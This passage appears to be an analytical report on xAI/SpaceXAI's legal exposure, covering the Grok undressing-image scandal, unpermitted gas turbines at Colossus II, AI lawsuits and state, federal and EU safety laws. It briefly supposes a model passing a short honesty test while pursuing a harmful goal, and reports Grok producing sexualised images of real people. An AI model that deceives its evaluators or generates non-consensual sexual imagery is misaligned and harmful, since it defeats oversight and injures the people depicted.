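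SpaceXAI replied that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. It said it now screens every prompt and checks every image. Some users surely tried to get around the safeguards, but this cannot explain most of the 3 million images in 11 days. Someone who typed "put her in a bikini" and got the picture had not circumvented anything. Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, so he knew about the trend two weeks before the main restrictions, although that does not show that he knew about images of children.

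SpaceXAI has also opposed new rules on such images. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that on 4 September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes, a setback for SpaceXAI. The Justice Department had supported Musk's side.

### The gas turbines at Colossus II

The AI unit powers Colossus II with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech. They allege that the companies broke the Clean Air Act by installing turbines without air permits between August and December 2025.

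The number of turbines has grown during the dispute, from 18 when xAI started in the summer of 2025 to at least 27 counted by the NAACP by April 2026. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which cites the news site Mississippi Today. In July Reuters counted 59 without federal permits and found that their potential emissions were far above the level at which a plant needs a permit. Nearby residents are mostly Black and already have high estimated rates of lung disease.

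xAI's best defence is that it asked first. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but ruled that the view did not bind her court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under the federal rules. She also rejected xAI's claim that citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

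The ruling lets the case continue and removes one of xAI's main defences, but it does not decide whether the company is liable. The regulator's advice could still help the company if the court sets a penalty, because following official guidance looks less blameworthy than ignoring the law.

The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or roughly 4% of the AI segment's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Courts often impose much less than the maximum. An order to switch off the turbines would probably hurt the company more, because those turbines alone can generate 495 megawatts, about a third of the AI unit's total computing capacity in June.

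The federal government has taken the company's side. On 19 October Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. Four days later the department asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). It cited national security and the military's use of Grok.

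The government has also appealed to the Fifth Circuit. In a supporting brief on 12 October, xAI wrote that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict. This may be a reason not to cut off the power suddenly, but it doesn't obviously affect whether the turbines needed permits. xAI could protect the military's access by running Grok elsewhere or installing better pollution controls.

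The case is still called *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.*, and the company was still filing as xAI in October. The NAACP did not originally name SpaceX as a defendant. Residents who object to the power plant's noise sued both companies in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. They may find it easier to show that SpaceX had a role, because the plant kept running after the merger. But under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, they would need evidence that SpaceX helped to run the plant.

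### Lawsuits over slowing down AI and over building it

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of plaintiffs sued the AI unit and its competitors for almost opposite reasons. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop companies from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) lists SpaceX's AI division among the defendants, along with Meta.

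"SpaceXAI" and "SpaceX's AI division" both refer to the AI unit rather than the rocket business, but neither is the name of a registered company. "SpaceXAI" was a trade name in September and also part of the name of SpaceXAI LLC. "SpaceX's AI division" could mean SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, its corporate parent or both. In the antitrust case, which company is meant affects whose assets the plaintiffs could claim if they won. It hardly affects whether there was an agreement, because US law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single party.

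The subscribers' case against SpaceXAI is hard to prove because antitrust law requires an agreement, and executives can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to one. The AI unit also spent $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of the year, which suggests it was not slowing down.

The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They do not have to prove an agreement. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but it is much harder to persuade a judge to halt a whole line of research, because courts usually leave such large decisions to legislatures.

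### The safety promises xAI made

xAI made its main safety promises before SpaceX bought it. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which asked developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. It released a draft in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for a revised version. On 20 August it published its *Risk Management Framework*, under the xAI name.

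The framework deals mainly with two dangers, people using Grok to cause mass harm and the model itself escaping human control. xAI set numerical limits for some of these risks:

- Grok should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons.
- It should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

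A clear limit is better than a vague promise because outsiders can check whether the company has kept to it. But the second limit is very loose, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass. The test is also weak evidence about loss of control, because a model could be honest in a short test and still pursue a harmful goal when it acted for longer.

Sexualised images are not among the main risks the framework covers, so xAI could have met every numerical limit in it while Grok was publicly generating images that undressed people.

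A public promise is not usually a contract, so members of the public could not simply sue xAI for breaking its safety framework. State officials, however, can treat a false safety claim as deceptive advertising, as Oregon and Virginia are doing with xAI's policies on sexual content. California now also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the operating company only changed its name, these duties still apply to it, even though its framework calls it xAI.

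### Which company the AI laws apply to

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about five times that amount.

The operating company, X.AI LLC, is the most obvious candidate for the developer. It sued in April to block Colorado's AI law, and *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) describes it as the developer of Grok. Baltimore alleges that X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC operate Grok together, so X.AI Corp. might also count as a developer. SpaceX would become one too if it trained a model itself. Musk's plan to run the AI business as part of SpaceX makes that more likely, because the same people may work for both companies.

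The strictest duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, meaning one that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. The revenue of SpaceX, X Corp. and other companies that Musk controls therefore counts.

The AI unit would probably meet the revenue threshold without SpaceX, since the AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. That figure includes advertising on X, so the operating company alone might have been closer to the threshold, but this does not matter because affiliates' revenue also counts. Counting the parent's revenue does not make the parent responsible for the developer's duties.

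A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The AI segment took in that much about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The law also addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and would not have covered the image scandal.

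New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definitions and the same $500 million threshold, again including affiliates. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

In July 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter commits the company to assess severe risks, keep a safety framework and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. xAI did not sign the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, and criticised parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Because the AI Act is binding, the company must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on those two subjects.

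The Act applies to the "provider", which can be a company that develops a model and sells it under its own name or trademark, so the renaming could have a legal effect. SpaceX applied for the SPACEXAI trademark, and the AI unit has used SpaceX's logo since October. A regulator could argue that this makes SpaceX a provider too, although the terms of service name its subsidiary, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which is stronger evidence that the subsidiary is the provider.

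Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. On 2025 figures, the maximum would be about $96 million if based on the AI segment alone and $560 million if based on the whole of SpaceX.

### Outside assessments of its safety work

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in its December 2025 safety index. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades depend on what the institute chooses to measure, and it gives companies credit for publishing documents as well as for being safe. But the institute had no obvious grudge against xAI, since Musk was one of its early donors.

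When Reuters asked for comment on the index, xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". It sent the same reply to journalists who asked about the sexualised images. SpaceXAI's statement in November was an improvement because it described specific safeguards that outsiders can test.

Researchers at rival companies had criticised xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results and risks. Although they were competitors, anyone could check that the card was missing. xAI published one on 20 August, six weeks after the release. This suggests that public pressure had some effect, though a safety report is most useful before people start using the model.

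### What a listed company has to disclose

As a private company, xAI did not have to disclose most of its legal problems. SpaceX must tell investors about important lawsuits and, under US accounting rules, record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.

SpaceX recorded $354 million for probable litigation losses in its first quarterly filing, published on 4 August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over Grok's deepfakes, privacy, patents and content moderation. The $354 million is less than 2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but the eventual losses could be higher. The figure excludes losses that are only possible or that nobody can yet estimate, and SpaceX calculated it before Oregon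 and Virginia sued.

The figure in the S-1 was higher, at about $530 million, according to *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* on the news aggregator Particle.news. If that is right, the reserve fell by a third within months. SpaceX may have paid some claims or reduced its estimates, so the fall does not by itself show that the legal risk had shrunk.

SpaceX also warned investors in the S-1 that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes increased its legal and regulatory risk, Particle.news reported. The warning protects SpaceX if shareholders later complain that it hid the danger. It may also help people suing over the images, because it shows that SpaceX knew by May that these modes were risky. Oregon already cites user figures for Grok and X from SpaceX's filings as evidence of how far harmful images could spread.
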